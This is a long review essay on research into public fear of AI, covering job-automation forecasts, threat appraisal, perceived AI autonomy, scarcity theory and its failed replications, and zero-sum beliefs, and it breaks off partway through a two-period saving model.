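*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) tested whether people are more alarmed by advanced AI when it is predicted to arrive sooner. In March 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, in which experts predicted that AI able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

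Together, the three texts modestly raised concern about unemployment but didn't change support for any of the policies. Nearer dates did not generally make people more worried. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the group given the date 2060 became significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable.

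That explanation is plausible, but the difference between the groups may be due to chance. With about 600 people in each group, an effect can be statistically significant in one and just miss significance in another even if it is equally strong in both. If people did doubt that AI would replace workers across the professions by 2026, their doubt seems reasonable so far, since payroll data showed no sign of widespread job losses by June of that year.

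Menon and Zhang's experiment shows only that one short text hardly changes Americans' beliefs about automation, though they call those beliefs "stubborn". Outside the experiment, the beliefs have changed. The share of workers who told the Boston Fed that they feared losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025, and from zero to 14% among people with doctorates. Perhaps using AI themselves, or hearing that large employers were citing it as a reason for layoffs, worried workers more than a forecast could.

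### Which skills threatened workers value

People who think AI threatens their job can worry, save money or try to become harder to replace. In nine studies with more than 2,300 participants, Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki found that the threat of automation leads people to emphasise creativity.

In one study, 295 people imagined being new graduates looking for work. Half read about competition from AI and automation, and half about competition from immigrants and foreign workers. They then chose three skills from a list of 12 to mention in a cover letter. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance?* (2026) reports that those who read about automation gave more weight to creative skills.

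The next study added a control group that read nothing about competition. Its members chose an average of 1.31 technical skills and 0.81 creative ones, and people who had read about foreign workers chose similarly. Those who had read about automation chose more creative skills (1.35) than technical ones (1.01). Because reading about foreign workers didn't produce this shift, competition in general doesn't explain it.

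The effect extended beyond cover letters. Science and engineering students and professional graphic designers became more interested in creative training after reading about automation. In another experiment, the same kind of text made people prefer an employer that stressed creativity to one that stressed analysis. Most of these studies took place before ChatGPT made it obvious that AI could write stories and produce pictures. In two more studies in 2023, participants were told that generative AI was good at creative work but still chose to emphasise their creative skills.

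These experiments are evidence that a perceived threat changes what people say they would do, and the response looks more like planning than panic. But the choices were hypothetical, and Dolan (2025) notes in *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* that most participants were college-educated and recruited online. Nobody checked whether any of them later took a creative course. The experiments also varied what people read about the threat, so they can't show whether fear or calm calculation produced the response.

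The participants may also have misjudged which skills to build. Gamez-Djokic told Dolan that people did not prioritise social skills in the same way, although machines can't easily replace those either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the payroll data that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through experience, which they took to include resolving conflicts and coaching others. They warn that the link is only suggestive, but it gives workers some reason not to neglect their social skills.

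## How a perceived threat from AI arises

Two people can agree about what AI will do and still react differently. Suppose Anna and Tomás are translators, and both expect AI to take over most of their work within three years. Anna trained as a nurse and could go back to it, while Tomás has no other qualification and a large mortgage. Tomás will probably be more frightened, but Anna may be the one who signs up for a refresher course. Psychologists explain such differences with *appraisal theory*, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they judge their situation, including what they think they can do about it.

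### Severity, exposure and coping

Kieslich and colleagues apply the Extended Parallel Process Model, which comes from research on health warnings, to AI. In this model, a person who hears about a danger judges how bad the harm would be, how likely it is to reach them, and whether they could do anything about it. If the harm seems serious and likely but they see no way to cope, they become afraid and avoid the subject. If they think they can cope, they act instead of becoming afraid, for example by learning more about the danger or trying to prevent it.

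Under this model, the most frightened people shouldn't be the most active. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that strong fear of AI could lead people to reject the technology or even protest. Rejection fits the model well, but protest doesn't, because people who protest usually think it might help.

The model also predicts that voters who expect extinction from AI but leave it out of their top issues will differ in how they respond to the threat. Those who think the danger is distant would be calm, while those who see no way to act would avoid the subject. A pollster who asks only how likely extinction is can't tell the two groups apart.

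The model is widely used, but Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that tests of it found no clear proof. Researchers do agree that people's views of the threat and of their ability to cope both affect whether a warning persuades them.

### Measuring threat separately from fear

Kieslich and colleagues designed their Threats of AI scale to measure the judgement that comes before fear. They give the example of someone applying for a loan that an AI system will approve or reject. The applicant judges how likely the system is to reject her and how much that would harm her, and becomes afraid only if the threat seems serious. She is probably not afraid of the computer itself. A poll that asked how afraid she is of "artificial intelligence" would not measure her judgement of the threat, and her answer might also reflect her memories of films about robots.

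The scale has 12 items, three for each of four things AI can do: recognise something, predict how it will develop, recommend an action, and decide on one. The researchers randomly assigned each of their 891 German respondents to rate AI in lending, hiring or medicine.

Software that predicts an applicant's performance at work scored about 3.7 out of 5 for threat, while software that predicts the course of a disease scored about 2.3. Participants were randomly assigned to a setting, so the setting must have caused most of that difference. Within medicine, software that only recommends a treatment scored about 2.4, far below software that decides on one. Kieslich and colleagues suspect that people object to losing control, but they didn't test this.

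Kieslich and colleagues describe the link between threat and fear as small. Respondents reported about 0.19 points more fear for each extra point of perceived threat from any one of the four functions, but the model predicts about 0.7 points more for someone who rates all four a point higher. This is only an association. Kieslich and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents thought they could cope, so they couldn't test the part of the theory that explains why some threatened people stay calm. They also didn't measure behaviour or intentions.

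### Realistic and symbolic threats

Social psychologists developed *integrated threat theory* to explain hostility between groups of people. It distinguishes realistic threats, which are dangers to material things, from symbolic threats, which are dangers to values or identity. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Threats to jobs, energy and human survival are realistic, and threats to human uniqueness, values and autonomy are symbolic. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator faces a realistic threat, which more money would ease. If she keeps all her clients but hates that a machine can do something she thought only people could do, the threat is symbolic and more money would not help.

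It isn't clear that people distinguish realistic threats from symbolic ones. In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) asked 148 people in China about each kind separately. Realistic items included the claim that robots threaten human safety, and symbolic items included the claim that robots blur the boundary between people and machines. The two sets of answers had identical correlations with worry about humanity's future (0.73) and with willingness to help others (−0.40). This may be because people who dislike robots agree with every complaint about them.

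### AI that sets its own goals

Many stories about dangerous AI involve a machine that makes its own decisions and has feelings. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults to find out which of these traits makes AI seem threatening. Everyone read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze blew in and Corion switched itself on, dropped its calculations and started reading about wind. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with various statements, for example that robots and AI may harm future generations.

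Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. In the first, with 254 people, the rise was about half a point. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, gives Cohen's *d*, which was 0.28. The results of the two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, convert to *d* values of about 0.24 and 0.11. A *d* of 0.11 means that if you pick one person at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion will see more harm in AI about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if autonomy had no effect.

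Random assignment makes this good evidence that autonomy causes perceived harm, but the effect is weak. In the first experiment, the description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, yet opinions about the danger of AI hardly changed. This may be because the harm questions were about robots and AI in general, and reading about one imaginary assistant needn't change people's minds about all AI. A question about harm from Corion itself might have produced a bigger difference.

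Sentience increased perceived harm when Pauketat and colleagues varied it alone (*d* = 0.32), but had no effect when they told participants about both sentience and autonomy. People who read only that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, so the increase in perceived harm likely came from their assuming that it could also act on its own. All of these results concern opinions, not behaviour. Autonomy did not affect support for banning advanced AI.

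*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* also points to loss of control. In a randomised experiment with 314 people, stories about AI controlling humans made participants more anxious about losing their jobs to it. The effect depended on how useful participants thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. A second study, of 1,189 people, found that those who saw AI as controlling humans were more anxious, though this is only an association.

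The experiment is evidence that people can start to fear for their jobs without losing them. By contrast, forecasts that gave earlier dates for automation generally didn't make Americans more worried. Perhaps a story about who is in charge is easier to imagine than a date, but nobody has compared the two directly. The researchers measured anxiety but not what people did about it.

### Jobs that seem to need a human

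People object to AI more in some jobs than in others. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), propose that people compare the qualities a job needs with the qualities they think AI could have, and are afraid when AI falls short. They surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

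Respondents first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of each job should be. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how far AI could have each trait at its full potential. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of seeing AI in each job. Dong and colleagues then calculated a score for every person and job:

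match = number of the eight traits on which AI's potential is at least as high as the job requires

Suppose a Canadian thinks a judge should score 95 for fairness and 80 for intelligence, and that AI could reach 60 for fairness and 90 for intelligence. AI then matches the job on intelligence but not on fairness. If it also matches on two of the other six traits, the match score is 3.

Each extra match went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, and the match score explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers. When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each job in each country, it explained 40%. Individual fear also depends on things like temperament and how readily someone gives high ratings, and averaging 500 people cancels out most of those differences. The score therefore predicts very poorly whether one person fears AI more than another, but it is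 much better at predicting which jobs worry people in which countries.

Even the 40% figure may overstate how much the theory explains. A simpler model that used only the required traits, and ignored what people thought of AI, explained 28.5% of the variation between the averages. The perceived potential of AI alone explained almost none of it. When Dong and colleagues allowed each job to have its own general level of fear, the share explained by the match score fell from 40% to 15%. People may mainly fear AI in jobs where they expect a lot from whoever does the work.

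AI judges ranked first or second for fear in all 20 countries, and people feared them considerably more than the model predicted. The predicted relationship didn't appear in China, Japan or Turkey, the three countries where fear was lowest. Dong and colleagues point out that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance.

The survey shows only an association. Dong and colleagues planned the analysis of individuals in advance, but not the one that produced the 40%. They didn't measure worries about unemployment or privacy, which could affect both the ratings of AI and the fear. They also asked how afraid people were, but not whether they would refuse treatment from an AI doctor.

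Their finding that people are less afraid of AI they think could be warm and fair seems to conflict with the idea of a symbolic threat, in which AI's growing resemblance to people threatens human uniqueness. Experiments in *The impact of anthropomorphism on perceived warmth-competence of AI* (Cui, Qiao and Liu, 2026) suggest that the kind of resemblance matters. When participants read about or imagined human-like AI, they saw it as warmer and became more willing to cooperate with it. When they saw pictures of robots, a human-like appearance made them less willing to cooperate, and this effect depended on how far they felt that robots threatened human uniqueness.

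In a separate experiment, realistic threat didn't change the effect of human-like qualities. Symbolic threats might therefore matter more for cooperation, but only the symbolic threat test used pictures, which could explain the difference. Cui and colleagues measured willingness to cooperate rather than actual cooperation.

### Anxiety about humanity and willingness to help

A threat from AI might also change how people treat each other. Researchers studying pandemics and natural disasters have found that a common danger sometimes leads people to cooperate and sometimes makes them more selfish. Xu and colleagues expected robots to make people less helpful by causing *collective anxiety*, which is worry about the future of one's whole group, in this case humanity. They tested this in eight studies.

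| Study | Participants | What differed | Measure of helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 27,901 Europeans | Perceived threat | Charitable giving in their country | Correlation of −0.13 |
| 1b | 26,751 Europeans | Perceived threat | Support for humanitarian aid | Correlation of −0.15 |
| 2 | 148 people online | Perceived threat | Agreement that helping matters | Correlation of −0.41 |
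| 3 | 270 people online | Video of capable or failing robots | Agreement that helping matters | 5.20 against 5.44 out of 7 |
| 4 | 270 people online | Writing about threats or help from robots | Likely behaviour in imagined situations | 4.86 against 5.11 |
| 5 | 400 people online | Article on robots as rivals or as a fad | Willingness to help a particular person | 3.76 against 4.26 for outsiders, no difference for insiders |
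| 6 | 270 people online | News about robots | Agreement that helping matters | 5.60 against 5.79 |
| 7 | 161 people at a university | Writing about threats or help from robots | Length of a letter to poor children | Letters 41% shorter |

The first three studies show only associations, and Study 1a is particularly weak. It matched each person's opinion of robots with their country's score for charitable giving, so it can't show that the people who feel threatened are the ones who give less. In the other five, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to conditions, so those studies can show cause and effect. The differences were mostly around a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

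Only Study 7 measured behaviour. Participants wrote about either threats or help from robots and then wrote an encouraging letter to children in poor areas. Letters were 41% shorter on average in the group that wrote about threats, but lengths varied widely, and a few very long letters could have shifted the averages a lot. If the writing task had made no difference, a gap this large would still have appeared by chance about 4% of the time. The paper reports an effect size of 0.25, but this seems to be a misprint, because its other figures imply about 0.025. If so, the task explained roughly 2.5% of the variation in letter length.

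These experiments had no neutral comparison group. Participants who weren't shown threatening material instead read that robots were a passing fad, watched robots fail or imagined robots helping people. People were less helpful after threatening material than after reassuring material, but the difference may partly reflect reassurance making people more helpful.

In Study 5, each participant named someone from a group they belonged to or from one they didn't. Robot threat reduced willingness to help the outsider by half a point but didn't affect willingness to help the insider. Xu and colleagues argue that robots divide people because robots seem to take resources that are already scarce, but they didn't measure whether participants felt anything was scarce.

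Xu and colleagues measured collective anxiety, and in Study 4 it statistically accounted for the fall in helpfulness. General negative emotions, such as fear or anger, did not clearly do so. Some items on the anxiety scale measure people's confidence that humanity will survive, which seems more like a belief than a feeling, so pessimism about the future might matter more than fear. But the researchers randomised what participants saw or wrote about robots, not how anxious they were, so even in the experiments the link between anxiety and helping is only an association.

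Capable robots may also affect people's sense of control. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* reports on research by Feng Yu, who also worked on the helping studies. Exposure to highly capable robots reduced people's feeling of mastery over their lives, which made them want clearer social rankings. A weak sense of mastery is close to what appraisal theory means by being unable to cope. But wanting clearer rankings is neither fear nor avoidance, so the theory may leave out some of the ways people respond when they feel helpless. This finding is again about preferences rather than behaviour.

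### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the 1980s that the public and experts judge risks differently because experts tend to think about expected deaths, while other people are also influenced by how a hazard feels. They worry more about *dread* risks, which seem catastrophic and impossible to control, and about *unfamiliar* ones, which are new and poorly understood. This would explain why many people are more afraid of nuclear power than of cars, although cars kill far more people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies this theory to AI, which it treats as a typical example of a new hazard that seems hard to control.

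The theory fits Pew's finding that the public is much more likely than AI experts to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But this finding doesn't show that people fear AI because they know little about it. Workers who use AI more are more afraid for their jobs. Field found that AI experts who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried. He points out that an expert in AI may not be an expert in its safety, just as a software developer may know little about cybersecurity.

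The audience at the Harvard event also doesn't fit that idea. Newcomers changed their answers most, but Kestin and Soares found no significant link before the talk between how much people had heard about the risk of extinction and how high they thought it was. A link appeared only afterwards (a correlation of −0.25), and the study had no comparison group, so the event may not have caused it.

None of this refutes Slovic, because he was describing hazards that are unfamiliar to everyone. A researcher who has worked on AI for 20 years has never seen a system that can outwit all of humanity, so that danger is new to her too. A direct test would be to ask experts and the public to rate different AI risks for dread, novelty and control, and then check whether those ratings explain the gap between the two groups. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* instead sorts American adults by their views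 of AI's risks and benefits and compares the groups' concerns about road safety. This comparison can show whether worry about one technology goes with worry about another, but not whether dread causes either.

Experts' concerns don't depend only on the severity of a risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts each picked, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), and both also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth for concern and only 20th for severity.

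The method may explain part of that gap, because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could pick their top concerns from the whole list. A fairly mild harm can also deserve concern if it is common enough. Dread probably doesn't explain the gap, because relying too much on a chatbot is one of the most familiar and least dramatic dangers of AI.

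## Whether scarcity makes people more afraid of AI

Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the people in their robot studies felt short of anything. Researchers who do measure that feeling have mostly studied borrowing and shopping, and few have asked about AI. The idea that a scarcity mindset causes fear of AI therefore rests mostly on a theory about poverty.

### How a shortage is supposed to change thinking

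The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out the theory in their book *Scarcity* (2013). They argue that a person who feels short of money keeps thinking about the shortage. This helps her with the urgent problem, so she may remember prices better and stretch her budget further. But she pays less attention to everything else, including the interest on the loan that gets her through the month. They call this *tunnelling*.

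They also think that worrying about money uses up mental capacity and leaves people worse at reasoning and self-control. They and their student Jiaying Zhao studied this by giving people in a New Jersey mall a reasoning test (Collins, 2022, *Replicating scarcity*). Half of them first had to consider situations such as a $300 car repair.

This theory doesn't explain prepping well. It is meant to explain why poor people take out expensive loans and go without insurance, which are failures to prepare for the future, whereas someone who fills a bunker with food is preparing for it. The theory fits panic buying better, because the goods themselves are scarce, but AI hasn't caused shortages in shops.

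### A game about blueberries

The main evidence for tunnelling is a 2012 paper by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir. In one experiment, people fired at targets in a game called Angry Blueberries. "Rich" players had 15 shots per level and "poor" players had three. The poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot (2.31 against 1.67), which the researchers saw as a sign of greater focus. When players could borrow shots from later levels at 100% interest, the poor borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich 2%. Borrowing lowered the poor players' scores, and the researchers concluded that scarcity had made them overlook its drawbacks.

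tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, offer a duller explanation. Targets disappeared once a player hit them, so a player's first shot on a level earned 2.81 points on average, while a rich player's fifteenth earned 0.69. Rich players kept firing after the easy points had gone, which pulled their average down. On the first three shots of each level, the two groups scored about the same. Players could also borrow only after running out of shots, which happened on 45% of levels for the poor and 2% for the rich. When they had the choice, the poor borrowed 69% of the time and the rich borrowed every time.

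The researchers then ran a new version that gave both groups the same number of chances to give up shots for insurance against a future "drought". Eight of the offers were good value and two were scams. Poor players bought an average of 4.7 good offers and rich players 4.9, a difference that could easily be chance, and poor players bought fewer of the scams. This is some evidence against the idea that scarcity makes people ignore future dangers, but being short of shots in a game is a mild kind of scarcity, and real poverty might have a stronger effect.

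De Bruijn and Antonides (2022), in *Poverty and economic decision making*, had found that most of the evidence supported tunnelling, but that problems with the methods prevented a firm conclusion. They found the evidence on mental capacity inconclusive. They now seem to have rated the evidence for tunnelling too highly, because the evidence for neglect comes mainly from the 2012 paper.

### How many scarcity studies held up

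In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies from papers that cite the 2012 paper, using samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Four of the 20 replications produced a statistically significant result. The effect was smaller than the original in 16 and went in the opposite direction in six.

Shah, Zhao, Mullainathan and Shafir replied in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). They had already found errors in how O'Donnell and colleagues analysed two of the studies. For example, the analysis left out people who had clicked zero times in one task and counted two people twice in another. The *Correction for "Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value"* (2022) fixed these errors, but the results hardly changed. One correlation rose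 from 0.027 to 0.033 and the other stayed at 0.09.

O'Donnell and colleagues also withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original's, and acknowledged that two of the 20 original effects had not been significant. The success rate is still between a fifth and a quarter, however these three studies are counted. A failed replication doesn't always settle the question. FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value*, an entry in an open-science register of replications, lists one failure and one success for a 2015 paper by Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan.

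The theory's defenders have a better argument, which O'Donnell and colleagues accept. The project included only studies that researchers could run online, often by asking people to remember or imagine a shortage. Some of the largest effects in the literature come from field studies in harder-to-reach communities. Being unable to pay the rent may well affect people in ways that a writing exercise can't.

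Three of the four successful replications made people feel short of money and then had them make a financial or consumer decision. The fourth was about physical pain. This is reasonable evidence that feeling poor changes how people handle money, but it gives little reason to expect that feeling poor makes them afraid of a new technology.

### Scarcity, poverty, inequality and zero-sum beliefs

People can feel short of money without being poor. A surgeon with a huge mortgage may feel she never has enough, while a pensioner with a small income and no debts may feel comfortable. *Inequality* describes a whole country, so it is the same for both. *Zero-sum thinking* is the belief that one person's or group's gain tends to be another's loss, and either of them could hold it.

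In *Scarcity mindset's positive association with using alternative financial services*, Rooney and Loibl (2026) measured the scarcity mindset by asking people how well three statements, such as "I am just getting by financially", described them. Scores correlated at 0.61 with difficulty paying monthly bills, so the two measures share about 37% of their variation (0.61²). The overlap is large, but many people feel short of money and can still pay their bills.

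Zero-sum thinking is linked to policy views on both the left and the right. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2026), a survey of 20,400 US residents, found that people who think this way tend to be more supportive of redistribution and affirmative action, but also of tighter limits on immigration. Someone who thinks AI companies can only grow rich at workers' expense might oppose AI without feeling short of anything themselves.

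### What scarcity could do to fear of AI

Carla and Ben are two imaginary office workers with the same salary. Each sees a 10% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, which would leave them $6,000 short over four months. Ben has $18,000 in savings and would have $12,000 left. Carla has $1,000, so she would have to borrow $5,000 or miss her rent. She has good reason to be more afraid than Ben, even though they agree about the risk. She would have that reason even if scarcity didn't change how she thinks, so a finding that poorer people fear AI more wouldn't by itself support Mullainathan and Shafir's claim that it does.

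Tunnelling would instead leave Carla with little attention for what AI will do in two years, and even less for human extinction. She might also decide that saving $20 a month will never get her out of trouble and put the money into something with a small chance of a large gain. She could even buy shares in an AI company and hope the technology succeeds.

| What scarcity does | Fear of losing a job to AI | Concern about extinction | Likely action |
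|---|---|---|---|
| Makes job loss costlier | Higher | Unchanged | Saving, if there is money to spare |
| Fixes attention on this month's bills | Lower, unless the loss seems close | Lower | Little preparation |
| Makes a large win more attractive | Could go either way | Unchanged | Risky investments |

It is hard to get a firm prediction about fear of AI from the theory of tunnelling. Pesch and colleagues complain that the theory doesn't define what falls inside the tunnel, so its supporters can explain almost any result afterwards. AI may seem remote to Carla today, but if her manager announces that software will replace her team next month, it becomes an urgent money problem and she may think about little else. Even a rise in her electricity bill could have this effect if she blames data centres for it. To test the theory, researchers would have to say before the study which dangers they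 count as urgent.

### Inequality and the threat to jobs

The largest study of the subject, Shoss and Ciarlante's *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?* (2022), is about inequality. It used interviews from March 2017 with 13,294 workers in the 28 countries then in the European Union. Workers rated, from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs and that they will destroy more jobs than they create. The researchers measured income inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it.

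Each extra point on the inequality index was associated with about 0.03 points more perceived threat, so a country 10 points more unequal than another would score about 0.3 points higher. That is a noticeable difference, given that individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.79. The estimate controls for national income, education and whether workers thought a robot could do their own job. But only 10% of the variation in answers was between countries, so most of the disagreement about robots was among people in the same country, who live with the same level of inequality.

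Workers who placed themselves in a lower social class also saw more of a threat, by about 0.08 points for each step down a five-step scale, or roughly a third of a point between the top and the bottom. This fits the idea that Carla has more to lose than Ben, but not the idea that money worries distract people from AI, at least when the question is about jobs. However, social class is only a rough guide to whether someone feels short of money, and the interviewers asked about jobs in general, not about fear.

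Shoss and Ciarlante found that the link between inequality and perceived threat was about as strong for people who placed themselves in a high class as for those in a low one. If inequality mattered because it leaves people feeling that they have too little, the link should be strongest at the bottom. They suggest that falling in status does more harm in an unequal country, which would worry people at every level. They didn't measure worry about status, so this is a guess, but it fits the result better than a scarcity mindset does.

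Shoss and Ciarlante also cite an earlier study in which neither economic conditions nor social protection consistently predicted fear of robots. This is a problem for the idea that fear depends on how much losing a job would hurt, since unemployment should be less frightening in countries that support the unemployed well. The comparison covers 28 countries, so other national differences could also explain the link with inequality. In 2017, most workers had never used anything like ChatGPT, so they may have been picturing factory robots.

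### People who feel poor and people who feel rich

Research on felt status is mixed. *Not a good judge of talent* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people who felt higher in status were less willing to let AI evaluate them. Chicago Booth's *Do You Trust Alexa?* describes research suggesting that people who don't feel well off may resist humanlike products because these could become "yet more people" able to make their lives difficult. Both could be right, since disliking an AI judge is different from disliking a humanlike product, and neither is the same as fearing unemployment.

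Kim (2016) manipulated participants' sense of their own wealth, a method that could help researchers test the effects of scarcity. Participants were asked to imagine winning a lottery or to report their income on different scales, which can make the same salary look high or low. They then judged whether a self-driving car should injure its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The experiment measured moral judgement about a kind of AI, not fear of it.

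### Cryptocurrency and expensive loans

There is better evidence linking a scarcity mindset to risky financial decisions. In *Scarcity Mindset as a Predictor of Cryptocurrency Investments*, Loibl (2025) used American survey data from 2,364 people in 2021 and 1,634 in 2018. People with a stronger scarcity mindset were more likely to make cryptocurrency and other risky investments, even after she controlled for other known predictors of investment. Loibl suggests that a chance of large gains appeals to people who think they don't have enough money.

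Rooney and Loibl found a similar pattern in borrowing among 24,349 Americans. Each extra point on their 3-to-15 scarcity scale was associated with 10% higher odds of having used a payday loan, pawn shop or similar service in the past five years. Someone at the top of the scale would have about three times the odds of someone at the bottom (1.10¹² ≈ 3.1). The link was stronger in households with incomes of $100,000 or more (15.6% per point) than in those below $50,000 (6.8%), so low income can't be the whole explanation.

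Both studies show only associations, and the financial choices could have caused the scarcity. Someone who took out a payday loan four years ago may be "just getting by" today because of the interest. A cryptocurrency investor who lost her savings would also feel short of money.

It also isn't clear that scarcity makes people enjoy risk. In Rooney and Loibl's data, people with a stronger scarcity mindset were slightly less willing to take financial risks (a correlation of −0.09). Scarcity theory predicts this caution, according to *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*. A cautious person might still buy cryptocurrency if she thinks safe saving will never be enough, or take out a payday loan because no bank will lend to her. Neither study covered AI, so they don't show whether people who feel scarcity bet on AI, fear it or ignore it.

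### When AI's gain looks like a human loss

The evidence about zero-sum beliefs is more direct. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which believing that AI gains at humans' expense made people more averse to it. People with these beliefs felt more strongly that AI threatens human identity, and they responded by denying that AI is competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI seemed superior and weaker when the task was dangerous, perhaps because few people mind losing a dangerous task. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much the beliefs matter.

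People can feel the symbolic threat in Wang's explanation however much money they have. To connect these results with scarcity, researchers would have to show that feeling short of resources makes people think in zero-sum terms, and the evidence for that is weak. Jingxuan, Changhao and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Conditions Constitute Zero-Sum Beliefs*, tried to replicate an earlier finding about economic conditions and zero-sum beliefs about success, and found little support for it. They still conclude that socioeconomic factors shape such beliefs, but their failed replication is a poor basis for that conclusion.

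### When scarcity makes people help their own group

Scarcity might affect how people treat each other even if it doesn't make them more afraid of AI. Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, review evidence that people who feel short of money give more to local charities than to international ones. They also cite a meta-analysis in which reminders of scarcity increased cheating only when it benefited the cheater's own group. This resembles Xu and colleagues' finding that a threat from robots made people less willing to help an outsider but not an insider.

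People sometimes favour their own group less when resources are scarce. Thai rice farmers did so less before the harvest than after it, when they had plenty, and researchers found something similar among coffee farmers in Guatemala. Civai and colleagues think this happens because farmers from different groups face the same hard season and expect to need each other's help. Cooperation also depends on what is scarce. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less, while people who mainly missed company cooperated more, because cooperation could bring company but not freedom.

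If the same holds for AI, the response to job losses may depend on who loses work. In a town where everyone depends on one call centre, people might help each other when AI replaces the staff. In a city where AI enriches programmers and puts translators out of work, the translators may see little reason to help the programmers. This is a guess, because none of the studies in the review involved AI.

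Some of the evidence in the review is also shaky. Civai and colleagues start from the claim that scarcity narrows attention, which Pesch and colleagues have since challenged. Civai and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper on how reminders of scarcity promote both selfish and generous behaviour, but FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity* lists the 2015 paper's replication as mixed. The reminders alone had no overall effect on behaviour.

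### The missing experiment

No published study seems to trace the whole path from feeling scarcity, to fearing AI, to hoarding. The closest research on the link between fear of AI and hoarding found that people spent money rather than stored supplies. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes five experiments in which people who lost work to AI or robots were drawn to status symbols, while those replaced by other people tended towards charitable giving.

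Researchers could test the whole path from scarcity to fear of AI to behaviour by recruiting low-income workers. It would be wrong to make anyone poorer, so they could give $1,000 to a randomly chosen half and check that those people feel less short of money. A week later, half of each group would read an article about AI replacing workers, and the rest would read about something else. Everyone would report how likely they thought they were to lose their job to AI, how harmful that would be, and how afraid they felt. They would then receive $50 to divide between cash, savings, stored food and a lottery-like investment.

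If scarcity makes people more afraid and fear makes them hoard, the article about AI should frighten workers more if they didn't get the $1,000, and lead them to put more of the $50 into food. If scarcity narrows attention, the article should affect them less. The researchers would have to compare how much the article changes choices within each group, because people with an extra $1,000 may already have stocked up on food. To tell whether fear caused the hoarding or just accompanied it, they would also need to vary fear separately, for example by giving some readers practical advice on protecting their careers.

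A small sample wouldn't be enough. Suppose the article's effect is larger in one group than in the other by *d* standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each of the four groups would need about this many people:

*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For a *d* of 0.2, the study would need 784 people in each group, or 3,136 in total, and the gifts alone would cost about $1.6 million. If the difference were only 0.11, as it was for autonomy in the largest experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, the study would need more than 10,000 people.

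A cheaper version could use paydays. Researchers could randomly assign each worker to take part just before payday, when money is tightest, or just after it. The shortage would be real and would cost the researchers nothing. But some workers may have enough savings not to notice the difference, and a few days without money may be too short to change what anyone thinks about AI.

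## Whether worried workers save more or less

Economists usually expect people who fear for their income to save more. But someone who expects AI to kill everybody has less reason to save. One person can have both fears, and so have reasons both to save more and to save less.

### Saving for a future that may not come

Suppose Leila earns 100 now and expects to earn 100 later, and divide her life into just those two periods. She will save until spending a little more now would give her as much satisfaction as she expects from spending it later, allowing for the chance that there is no later. In symbols:

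u′(c₁) = *s* × E[u′(c₂)]

Here c₁ is what she spends now, c₂ is what she spends later, and u′ is the extra satisfaction from spending one more unit. E is the average over the incomes she might have, and *s* is the chance that there is a future to spend in. Economists often assume "log utility", which makes u′(c) equal to 1/c, so an extra pound matters twice as much to someone who spends half as much.

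Now let AI threaten Leila's job, with a 20% chance that her later income is only 40. If she saves an amount *a* and earns no interest, the condition becomes:

1/(100 − *a*) = *s* × [0.8/(100 + *a*) + 0.2/(40 + *a*)]

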